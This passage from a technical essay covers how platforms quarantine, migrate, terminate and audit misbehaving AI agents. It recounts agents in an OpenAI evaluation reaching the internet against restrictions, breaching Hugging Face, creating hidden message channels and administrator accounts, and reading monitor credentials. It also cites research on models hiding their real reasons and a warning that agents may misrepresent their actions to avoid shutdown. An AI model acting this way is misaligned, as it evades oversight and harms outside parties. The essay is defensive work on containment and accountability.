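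The draft is also unclear about what happens after the five minutes. It requires a routine that processes expired quarantines, which suggests that the agent is released, but it also lists "quarantine period exceeded" among the reasons for killing an agent. These outcomes are very different for the agent's owner, and neither requires anyone to review the case first. Five minutes may be enough for an automatic check of recent tool calls, but a person will rarely finish an investigation in that time.

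### Migration

Moving a running agent requires moving everything it needs to continue, including its files, its conversation with the model, the programs it has started and any work in progress, such as a half-completed order. The model usually runs on other machines and can stay where it is.

When an agent migrates, the platform's records about it must move too, including the orders it has placed today and the most sensitive data it has read. Without these records, the new machine would apply its rules as if the agent had done nothing yet. An agent that had read the owner's price ceiling on one machine could then email a supplier from another without triggering the rule that forbids this.

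*Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Christopher Clark, Keir Fraser and colleagues, 2005) describes how to move a whole virtual machine with hardly any interruption. The system copies the machine's memory while the machine keeps running, then copies the parts that have changed since, and repeats this until little is left to copy. It then pauses the machine, copies the rest and resumes the machine at the destination. In tests, the pause was as short as 60 milliseconds.

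If the machine has *M* gigabytes of memory, changes *D* gigabytes a second and the network carries *B* gigabytes a second, the amount left after *n* rounds is

*M* × (*D*/*B*)^*n*

If an agent has 4 GB of memory and changes 0.2 GB of it a second, and the network carries 1 GB a second, 0.032 GB is left to copy after three rounds. The pause then lasts about 0.03 seconds, and the whole move takes about 5 seconds. If the agent changes memory faster than the network can carry it, the remainder never shrinks, and the platform has to pause the agent for the full copy.

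The platform can often move an agent without copying its memory. An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, so the platform can wait for a step to end, save the agent's files and conversation, and restart it elsewhere. This loses any program the agent left running.

Migration can break an agent's connections if its network address changes, and a website may ask it to log in again. The agent also loses access to any key locked to the old machine's hardware. The most dangerous failure is for the old and new copies to run at once, because both may place the same order. The platform must confirm that the old copy has stopped before it lets the new one act. If it can't reach the old machine, it should withdraw the old copy's credentials first.

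Moving an agent to another machine protects its neighbours when the harm comes from the combination of programs on one machine, such as two agents competing for the same cache. If the agent itself is the cause, moving it only relocates the harm, since an agent that floods a supplier with requests can do so from anywhere. The operator could move a hostile agent to an empty machine with stronger isolation, which amounts to quarantine.

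If an agent may have taken control of its machine, moving the other agents off that machine is also risky, because they may be compromised. The operator should rebuild those agents from clean copies and keep the old machine as evidence.

No published study appears to have tested migrating language-model agents in response to misbehaviour. The case for it rests on results from CPI² and from virtual machines in general, which don't show how often an agent would complete its task correctly after a move.

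### Termination

To end an agent completely, the operator has to stop its execution, revoke its credentials, stop its child agents, prevent a relaunch and deal with its unfinished work.

#### Stopping execution

A platform can ask a program to exit or have the operating system end it. Asking gives the program time to save its work, but a faulty or hostile program can ignore the request. An operator who needs evidence can freeze the program, copy its memory and then end it. Freezing stops the harm immediately, so the copy doesn't have to be quick.

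To stop an agent, the operator has to stop both the model and the sandbox where its code runs, which are often on different machines. If the operator stops only the model, a script that the agent started earlier keeps running. If the operator stops only the sandbox, the model may continue to send requests to tools that run elsewhere. In the best case, OpenAI's Control Room system can reportedly stop a model's output 35 seconds after the order. An agent at Microsoft's Ring 3 limit could send 185 requests in that time. The 35 seconds does not include the time before somebody gives the order.

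Microsoft's kill switch ends an agent by calling a function, known as a callback, that a developer has registered in advance for that agent. By default, the switch waits five seconds for the callback to finish. If nobody registered one, or if it fails or takes too long, the system records the kill with the field "terminated" set to false. The design is sensible because it separates an order to kill from a successful kill. But an operator who counts kill records without reading that field will believe that agents have stopped when they are still running.

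As the draft is written, the system also removes the agent from the kill switch's register after every attempt, even a failed one. If the agent is still running, a second attempt would presumably fail too, because the system would no longer have a callback for it. The operator therefore needs another way to stop the agent without relying on the agent's own software, such as shutting down its virtual machine from outside.

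#### Revoking credentials

Stopping the agent does not cancel its credentials. Anyone who has copied a token can still use it, and so can a program the agent left on another machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that isolating a single host may not stop an agent that can use many connected services. They called for more work on credential revocation and on containment based on what an agent is authorised to do instead of where it runs.

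How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. If a service verifies only a token's signature and expiry date, it will accept a revoked token until the token expires. The purchasing agent's tokens last an hour, so a token revoked at a random moment would work for another 30 minutes on average. If the service checks each token with the platform, or if a supervisor outside the sandbox holds the real credentials, the operator can cut off access within seconds.

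The operator can revoke only credentials it knows about. Saul advises organisations to list an AI system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. Even a complete list of what the platform issued will omit credentials the agent found and accounts it created, so the operator has to search the logs for these.

#### Stopping child agents

If the operator stops a child agent first, its parent may replace it. The operator should therefore block the whole task tree from starting new agents and then stop every member. Stopping a tree of 364 agents at one per second takes about six minutes, and the remaining agents keep working during that time. On a single machine, Linux can end all the programs in a group with one command. For agents spread over several machines, the platform needs a record of which agent started which, or linked tokens that it can cancel together,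 as in Fernandez's protocol.

#### Preventing a relaunch

Many platforms restart failed programs automatically, since most failures are accidents. They treat a killed agent as a crash and restart it too, so the operator has to remove the instruction to keep the agent running, along with any schedule or message that could start it. The operator also has to check for anything the agent left behind that might restart it. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch includes a block on restarting.

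Blocking one agent's name is not enough if the same configuration can run under another name. The operator should therefore also block the cause, whether it is a skill, a web page, a model version or an owner's account.

#### Unfinished work

Microsoft's design deals with unfinished work before terminating an agent. The system looks for a substitute agent registered for the same session and hands it each step in progress. If the handover fails, the system marks the steps for compensation, meaning they need to be undone. This order suits an agent that is only too slow, but it leaves a dangerous agent running during the handover. When an agent may have been hijacked, the operator should freeze it before handing over its work.

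A substitute agent that receives the old agent's conversation also receives any instructions planted in it. It is safer to give the substitute only the owner's original request and a list of what outside services confirm has already happened.

For tasks with several steps, the draft borrows the saga, a method from databases in which each step has a matching action that undoes it. For example, the purchasing agent might reserve part of a budget, place an order and pay for it. If a later step fails, the system refunds the payment, cancels the order and releases the budget, in that order. By default, it tries a failing step three times, for up to 300 seconds each time, so up to 15 minutes can pass before it starts to undo anything.

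Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a sent email, and a supplier may refuse to cancel an order. The operator also may not know whether the last order went through. If each order carries a unique number and the supplier ignores repeats of the same number, a replacement agent can safely send the order again. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the supplier whether it received the order.

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

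OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, is an unusually detailed record of a company trying to stop its own agents. It covers the breach of Hugging Face in July and includes the following alerts and decisions, with times in UTC.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes none |
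| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert about activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping was not required |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt service came online with new restrictions | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
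| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitor flagged unusual use of internal identities | Staff investigated |
| 19 July, 17:37 | The investigation had linked the alert to the evaluation | Staff began stopping the runs |
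| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from starting |
| 23–29 July | Staff reported on 23 July that all work with the main model's family had stopped | They found and shut down one more version on 29 July |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff traced it to the right evaluation, but the decision about how to respond failed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the agents' communication was.

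On 5 July, staff preserved evidence, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service, which is much of what a good termination requires. But they let the evaluations resume within two days, and agents were back on the internet within about another day. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses had failed after the rebuild, which could have made the repair look complete, but those failures showed only that those particular attempts no longer worked.

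On 19 July, the first shutdowns came five and a half hours after the alert. Within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool itself, as Axios also reported. A reversible pause at the time of the alert would have prevented this. A quarantine of Microsoft's default length, five minutes, would have expired long before staff began to stop the runs.

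Cleaning up took even longer. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The last version of the main model's family kept running for ten days after the alert, although staff had reported the family shut down on 23 July. A company can struggle to find every copy of a model even when it owns the models, the machines and the logs.

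OpenAI has since changed its default. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a mechanism to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers, and tools to halt particular types of agent or task.

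The new rule requires a pause when there is doubt, whereas in June the evaluation was allowed to continue. A hosting platform could apply the rule only to selected alerts, because the earlier monitor raised about 1,000 false alerts a day, and any that reviewers didn't reach in time would leave an innocent owner's agent paused. The rule becomes practical with a second check that passes on 19 alerts a day to reviewers. Even then, an agent at the Ring 3 limit could send 18,000 requests during an hour of notification and review.

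### The US government's practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents go beyond their instructions. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term that, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order now requires US agencies to use. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

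The practices cover what the agencies call a control incident, in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. When it first responds, a hosting platform often can't tell whether an action was instructed.

#### Shutdown and monitor outages

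The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected agents and pausing similar ones, according to the National Law Review. The operator should then revoke any credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove hidden channels and anything that could restart the activity. Pausing similar agents makes sense when they share a model and a task, as OpenAI's did. On a platform with many owners, "similar" could include thousands of unrelated agents that use the same model, so the operator needs a narrower test, such as whether the agents used the same skill or web page.

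The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should also decide in advance when to shut agents down because a monitor has stopped working or somebody has tampered with it. These two cases call for different responses. On the invented platform, agents take about 6,900 actions during a ten-minute outage. If harmful actions are as rare as usual, the expected number among them is 0.07, which hardly justifies stopping 10,000 agents. The operator could hold payments and deletions and let other actions continue. But if an agent caused the outage, the usual rate no longer applies, because the agent probably had a reason to disable the monitor. The operator should then stop every agent that could have done it.

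#### Evidence and checks before restart

Under the practices, organisations should preserve the model's weights, the environments, the logs and the actions that safeguards rejected, as far as they are needed for an investigation. Rejected actions can show what an agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and any model used to cross-check them should come from a different family than the agent's, presumably because related models may share blind spots.

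Most hosting platforms can't preserve the weights of models that other companies run, but they can record the exact model version and keep the inputs and outputs. Rerunning the agent on the same inputs may still give different results, so the original record matters more than the ability to rerun it.

Before agents restart, the operator should rebuild from versions it has verified and fix the weaknesses that the agents used. It should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. It should then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why these checks are useful, but a replay tests only the route that agents took last time, and in July they found another.

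No evidence yet shows how well the practices work, because they are new and voluntary. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response, perhaps with a separate part on harm from misuse or malfunction. The plan has no deadlines. Participants in the May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

#### Outside victims

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises NIST's practices. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and that about half affected an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none was in the NIST document's main audience.

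His company sells security products to potential victims. The document does recommend notifying everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those who were not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. The criticism is stronger on what victims have to do for themselves. The practices call for an operator to revoke the credentials it controls, but if an agent has obtained a supplier's password, only the supplier can change it, and the supplier can't do so until someone tells it.

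Notice can come very late. The same account reports that OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies. It also notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone or about to disappear when notice arrives.

The invented platform keeps metadata for 30 days and sealed content for seven, so its own records would disappear even sooner. When it opens an incident, it should immediately stop deleting records, but only for the agents and suppliers involved. It should also tell a supplier about suspicious orders as soon as it has quarantined the agent, even if it doesn't yet know whether the cause was a bug or a hostile owner. The supplier can then hold the goods, which does little harm if the orders turn out to be genuine.

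## Recording the reason for each action and letting owners contest it

When the operator slows or stops an agent, the platform's activity log lists what happened and when, such as an order sent at 10:41 and a limit lowered at 10:42. The owner will also ask why, and so may the operator's staff when they return to the case a month later. A rationale record is a stored statement of what the platform did to an agent, the evidence and rule it relied on, and why it chose that response.

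Microsoft's draft specification for its Agent Governance Toolkit covers recording actions well, but recording the reasons for them only in part. Each entry in its audit log holds identifiers, the action, the time and two hashes, but has no field for a reason. Quarantine and kill records give the reason as one of six fixed codes, such as "behavioral_drift", and kill records add a free-text field for details. From the code alone, an owner learns what kind of problem the platform suspected, but not which actions were unusual. The draft has no field for the alternatives the platform considered or for how the owner can object.

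Activity logs alone may not settle a dispute. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a mistaken payment that several agents approved together. Each agent made only a small decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can easily establish which component caused the error. Recording the reason for each action when the platform takes it reduces some of this work, because the record links the action to the evidence.

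### One complete record

Suppose the purchasing agent orders ten boxes of paper from the same supplier four times in 38 minutes. The owner's staff approved each order, which makes a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out. The platform throttles the agent and stores this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | R-0417, created 12 November 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Agent | purchasing-01, Ring 2, with the versions of its model, harness and skills |
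| Owner | Account 5581, a registered company |
| Response | Throttle: at most one new order an hour. Price searches, supplier replies and confirmations continue at full speed |
| Evidence | Tool calls 88121, 88130, 88144 and 88152, from 10:03 to 10:41, each for ten boxes at £180 from supplier 2207. The owner's staff approved all four. Confirmations took four to nine minutes |
| Rule | Duplicate orders, version 7: more than three identical orders to one supplier in 60 minutes |
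| Confidence | 5% probability of a fault. Staff confirmed a fault in 40 of the last 800 alerts under this rule |
| Alternatives | Expected loss: do nothing 50, throttle 25, quarantine 42, terminate 286 |
| Reason for the choice | Throttling had the lowest expected loss. The cause is unknown |
| Duration | Until 13 November, 10:42 UTC, or until the owner confirms the total quantity |
| Decided by | Policy engine, automatically. No person reviewed the decision |
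| How to contest | Reply to the notice by 12 May 2027. A person will answer within one working day |
| Integrity | Hash of this record and of the previous one |

The losses come from the expected-loss rule. The confidence entry includes its basis because nobody could check "5%" on its own. The rule's version matters because the operator may change the rule before anyone reads the record. Stating that the cause is unknown stops a later reader from treating the throttle as proof of misconduct.

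The platform should record the reason for an action in the same operation that carries it out. If staff write the record only after the owner complains, they already know what happened next and may choose a justification that played no part in the decision. When people learn more, they should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

Most decisions don't need this much detail. When the policy engine allows a price search, it is enough to record the number of the rule that allowed it.

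### What the records are useful for

The duplicate-order rule wrongly flags owners who supply four branch offices. If the platform stores only "duplicate orders" as the reason, these mistakes look like every other alert. If it stores the evidence, staff can compare the cases in which owners turned out to be right and notice that most had four different delivery addresses. They can write version 8 of the rule, which also requires the orders to share a delivery address, and test it on the evidence from the old cases before they switch it on.

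Records also let the operator check whether it treats similar cases alike. Suppose staff applied the same rule to similar evidence and suspended 30 of 100 agents belonging to new owners, but 10 of 100 belonging to established owners. New owners may be riskier on average, which could justify the gap, or staff may be more reluctant to suspend large customers' agents. The reasons staff recorded at the time help the operator distinguish between these explanations.

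Content moderation offers some evidence that giving reasons changes behaviour. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that moderators were less likely to have to remove a user's later posts if the user had received an explanation for an earlier removal. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which is encouraging for a platform that must automate most of its notices. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so communities that explain removals may differ in other ways too. The result also applies much better to an owner with a faulty agent than to a hostile owner.

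Recorded reasons can be inaccurate. Since 2023, the EU has run a public database in which online platforms file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million statements from eight large social media platforms and found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent and that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure. An operator that wants to learn from its records therefore has to check a sample of them against the original evidence.

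In a lawsuit, an operator can use its records to show that it acted on reasonable evidence and considered a milder response, but the owner's lawyers can also use them to show that it ignored its own rules. An operator that keeps no records to avoid this risk would struggle to defend even its good decisions.

### Where the reason comes from

When a decision follows from a rule, the policy engine can report that rule. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, returns each decision with the identifiers of the policies that determined it. If a prohibition blocks an order, the response lists that prohibition, which overrides any permission. If no policy permits the order, Cedar denies it by default and the list is empty. The platform can then record that no rule allowed the order, but it has to do further work to tell the owner which permission was missing.

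Open Policy Agent lets a policy's author choose what the policy returns, including a message from each denial rule, such as "order exceeds £200". It can also log every decision with its input, result and policy version, mask private fields, and produce a trace of the rules it evaluated.

Such reports are reliable because the software that made the decision also generates the report. But they cover only the last step. If a language model rates an order as probably fraudulent and a rule blocks everything above a certain rating, the engine correctly reports that the rating was too high, but not why the model gave that rating.

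#### Whether models' stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can always write a reason for its action, and it will usually sound plausible. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasons are complete in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

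*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues, tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models argued for "yes" both times, or "no" both times, with different supporting facts. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way at a rate of 13%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at a rate of 0.04%.

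The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. A model may be consistent across a pair of questions and still leave out a hint that swayed it. METR also found in 2025 that models nearly always revealed their use of a hint when the hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long investigation than about a quick yes-or-no verdict, which is what most of a platform's automatic checks produce.

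All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models is some reason not to assume that the problem has disappeared. The agent's own account of what it did deserves even more caution. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

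The operator can test a stated reason by changing the input. Suppose a model blocks an order and the stated reason is repeated purchases. Staff run the model 20 times on the original input and 20 times with the earlier purchases removed. It blocks the order 19 times in the first set and 18 in the second, so the repetition hardly mattered. If removing the owner's country lowers the count to three, the country was probably the real cause, although the stated reason didn't include it. The three sets of runs take 60 model calls, so the operator should reserve this test for appeals and a random sample of other cases.

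The record should store three things separately: the rule the engine applied, the model's rating and version, and the model's written explanation, labelled as such. If a model rewrites the record in friendlier language for the owner, the original fields should remain the official reason.

### Showing that nobody altered the record

A record that the operator can quietly edit is of little use to an owner in a dispute. A hash chain makes editing harder. Each new record *n* gets a hash that depends on its contents and on the previous hash:

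*h*ₙ = H(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Microsoft's draft links the records in its audit log in a chain of hashes. If somebody changes record 500 in a chain of 1,000, its hash no longer matches. If they correct that hash, record 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end. Anyone who verifies the log recomputes every hash in order, and must treat the whole chain as compromised if any of them doesn't match.

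A person who controls the entire log can alter a record and recompute all the later hashes. An ordinary computer can do this for a million records in about a second, and the altered chain then passes every check. The same person can delete the most recent records without breaking any link. To prevent this, somebody outside the operator's control must hold a copy of a recent hash. Microsoft's draft allows the platform to send a session's final hash to an outside store but does not require it.

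The Airlock prototype does this continuously. Besides isolating the agent, it keeps a log, which Abdollahi and colleagues call an agent ledger, of the policies in force, the decision on each file request, and each connection that the agent requests or that leaves the machine. To save space, it combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record. Every two seconds by default, it computes a combined hash of the new records and sends it to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that allows entries to be added but not changed and returns a signed receipt. Each entry there also contains up to 8 KB of the records, so part of the evidence survives even if an attacker deletes every local copy.

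The agent ledger writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so an inspector can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped. The first record in each chain is an attestation of the software that writes the log, which prevents someone from passing off a log written by other software as genuine.

Encrypted web connections wait until the outside ledger has confirmed their record, because nobody can undo a connection once it is made. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds per connection. A typical benchmark task opened 14.6 connections, and the average task took 95.0 seconds with the ledger and 91.4 without it, an increase of 4%. File requests, unencrypted web requests and address lookups don't wait, so an attacker who takes over the supervisor's machine could erase the last few seconds of their records.

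| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that the operator keeps | Nobody changed an entry and left the later hashes as they were | That the operator didn't rewrite or shorten the chain |
| Hash chain with hashes stored outside | The entries already existed in this form when the outside party received the hash | That the entries are true, or that the operator recorded everything |
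| Airlock's agent ledger | Also which attested software wrote the entries and which policies were in force | Why the agent acted, or that a permitted action was harmless |

Entries written after an attacker takes over Airlock's supervisor prove nothing, because the attacker controls their contents. The method also relies on an honest ledger service, so an owner in a dispute with Microsoft might prefer a different company to hold the hashes.

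A platform could anchor its rationale records in the same way. A throttle should take effect immediately, and its record can follow within seconds. Termination is harder to reverse, so the platform could freeze the agent first and wait a quarter of a second for the receipt before terminating it. If the platform combines the records' hashes in a tree, an owner can check one record without seeing anyone else's. For a group of a million records, the proof is 20 hashes.

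None of this works if agents can edit the log before it reaches the chain. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs.

### Objections to keeping reasons

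Storage cost is the weakest objection to keeping these records. If a record takes 3 KB and the invented platform acts on all 1,010 daily alerts, that comes to about 3 MB a day, or 1.1 GB a year. Full records for all 1,000,000 daily actions would need about 1.1 TB a year, which is still affordable, but most of them would be useless. The agencies' complaint about huge, repetitive logs applies to records of everything an agent reads and writes. A short record with fixed fields makes those logs easier to search.

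Privacy is a more serious concern, because the evidence may include a price ceiling or a clerk's name. As with audit logs, the operator can put only hashes in the record and keep the content in sealed storage. The operator should keep the evidence a record cites until the appeal period ends, and delete the rest on schedule. In the example, the operator would keep four orders out of about 100 actions that day.

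Owners could also use the reasons to learn to avoid detection. The risk depends on the rule. Someone who knows the duplicate-order rule can send three identical orders an hour, or 72 a day, without triggering an alert, so the operator needs a separate daily limit whether or not it publishes the rule. If that limit is low enough to prevent serious harm, publishing it has no downside and helps honest owners.

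Revealing a detector's settings weakens it more if it looks for slow patterns. The running total described earlier subtracts an allowance of 0.3 unpaid orders a day, so an owner who knows this can leave about nine orders a month unpaid without ever triggering an alert. For such detectors, the operator can withhold the allowance and the threshold but still tell the owner which orders were unpaid and which term of the contract this broke. It should reveal nothing about decoys. An independent reviewer should still see the whole record, because otherwise the operator could use the need for secrecy as an excuse to conceal a bad decision.

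If early disclosure might lead a suspect to destroy evidence, the operator can send notice of the restriction immediately and send the details after it has secured the evidence. The notice should include the date when the details will be sent.

### What the law requires

#### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict the user's content, payments, access or account. The statement must cover the type and duration of the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to challenge the decision.

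An agent host stores instructions and files at the agent owners' request, so it probably counts as a hosting service. But the duty to give reasons arises only when the host acts because information from the user is illegal or breaks the host's terms. Closing an account over a malicious skill fits that condition well. Slowing an agent for repeating orders fits less clearly, because the problem is the agent's conduct, not the stored information. An operator can avoid the question by giving reasons in both cases.

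The DSA's rules on internal complaints cover fewer hosts. They apply to online platforms, which distribute users' information to the public, and exempt small companies. A public registry of skills could be covered, but a host of private agents probably isn't. Covered platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't leave decisions on them entirely to software.

#### The Platform-to-Business Regulation

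The EU's Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation protects companies that sell through online intermediaries. Under Article 4, an intermediary must give its reasons by the time a restriction or suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service completely, with exceptions such as repeated breaches. An intermediary that faces an urgent threat can therefore suspend a company at once while the notice period runs.

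The Regulation covers services that help businesses offer goods or services to consumers. It would not protect the purchasing agent's owner, who uses the platform to buy from other businesses, but it might protect a company that offers its own agents to consumers through a marketplace.

The Regulation was still in force in late October 2026, although, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission had proposed to repeal it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their own position. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains that this position would repeal only parts of the Regulation, and that Parliament still had to adopt a mandate before talks could begin. A Council compromise text provides for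 a review of the remaining articles every three years.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Their providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that buys office paper would not.

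These duties do not apply yet. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* reports that the deadline for high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by separate EU safety laws, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists the amending law as in force since 27 July 2026.

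The host may be neither the provider nor the user of a high-risk agent, but the provider and user will expect the host to keep logs for them. Microsoft's draft sets a default retention period of 180 days for detailed log entries, which is at least a day short of six months, so an operator would have to extend it slightly. The logging duty covers what the AI system did and does not oblige the host to explain why it stopped the system.

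#### Automated decisions about people

An individual owner may have stronger rights than a company. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person has the right to human review and to contest the result. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this article to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. A court could reach the same conclusion about a host that bars a self-employed owner if its reviewers only click to confirm what the software proposes.

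### An appeal from start to finish

An appeal has to settle whether the evidence at the time justified the response and whether the response should continue now. The throttle in the example was reasonable even though the agent was 95% likely to be innocent. If the owner shows that it wanted forty boxes, the operator should lift the throttle without having to admit a mistake.

1. The owner replies to the notice, quotes the record number and adds evidence, such as the supplier's confirmation. This costs nothing.
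2. The platform stops deleting the evidence in the case and preserves the agent's files. Google's sandboxes, for example, expire after seven days without new work, so an owner who won an appeal on day eight could find nothing left to restore.
3. A person who took no part in the original decision reads the full record and the new evidence. For a stopped agent, the reviewer answers within hours. A throttle that has already ended can wait a few days.
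4. The reviewer upholds, softens or reverses the response and adds the reasons to the record.
5. If the reviewer finds that the response was wrong, the platform restores the agent's files and permissions, issues new credentials and removes the offence from the owner's history. It also reverses any penalties that spread to connected agents.
6. An owner whom the operator has barred can take the case to an independent reviewer.

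Restoring the trust score takes care because Microsoft's hourly deduction for inactivity would continue while the agent is stopped. If an operator mistakenly stopped an agent with 650 points for two days, it would lose 96 points and could drop from Ring 2 to Ring 3.

The time needed to review appeals depends on how often the platform acts. If it acted on all 1,010 daily alerts, a tenth of the owners appealed and each case took half an hour, reviewers would need about 50 hours a day. With the second check, which leaves 19 alerts, they would need about one hour a day. Since appeals can help deliberate offenders escape, as they did in Pitt and colleagues' simulations, the operator may need to limit owners who repeatedly file baseless appeals.

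Few people appeal automated decisions, but many of those appeals succeed. In its first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021), YouTube counted more than 720 million automated copyright claims in six months. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million. Some won only because the claimant did not respond. Some undisputed claims may also have been wrong, since people may not understand a notice or may fear that disputing it will make things worse.

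An operator should also review cases in which nobody appealed. Suppose it terminates 1,000 agents in a year, 20 owners appeal and 12 win. Those 12 cases give a known error rate of 1.2%. If staff then check 100 of the other 980 cases and find ten mistakes, the total number of wrongful terminations is probably closer to 110.

### What a wrongful termination costs

The owner's loss depends on how much of its business relied on the agent. Suppose the operator terminates the purchasing agent by mistake and restores it after two days. The owner's staff place ten orders by hand, at 20 minutes each, which costs £100 at £30 an hour. Setting up the agent again takes four hours, or £120. Nobody knows whether the agent's last order went through, so somebody repeats it, and the supplier refuses to take back the second delivery, which adds £180. The total loss is £400.

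A company that has built a product on the platform could lose far more. If 1,000 customers each pay it £2 a day for an agent, refunds for two days come to £4,000. If 5% of them leave, it also loses £36,500 in yearly revenue. The company may recover little of this, because cloud contracts commonly exclude lost profits.

The operator can ask owners for these figures during an appeal and store them with the record. The operator can then use real values in the expected-loss rule, instead of guesses, for the loss from punishing an innocent owner. If appeals showed that wrongful termination typically caused an owner of this kind a loss of 3,000 instead of the 300 assumed earlier, the probability of fault needed to justify termination over quarantine would rise from about 79% to 98%.
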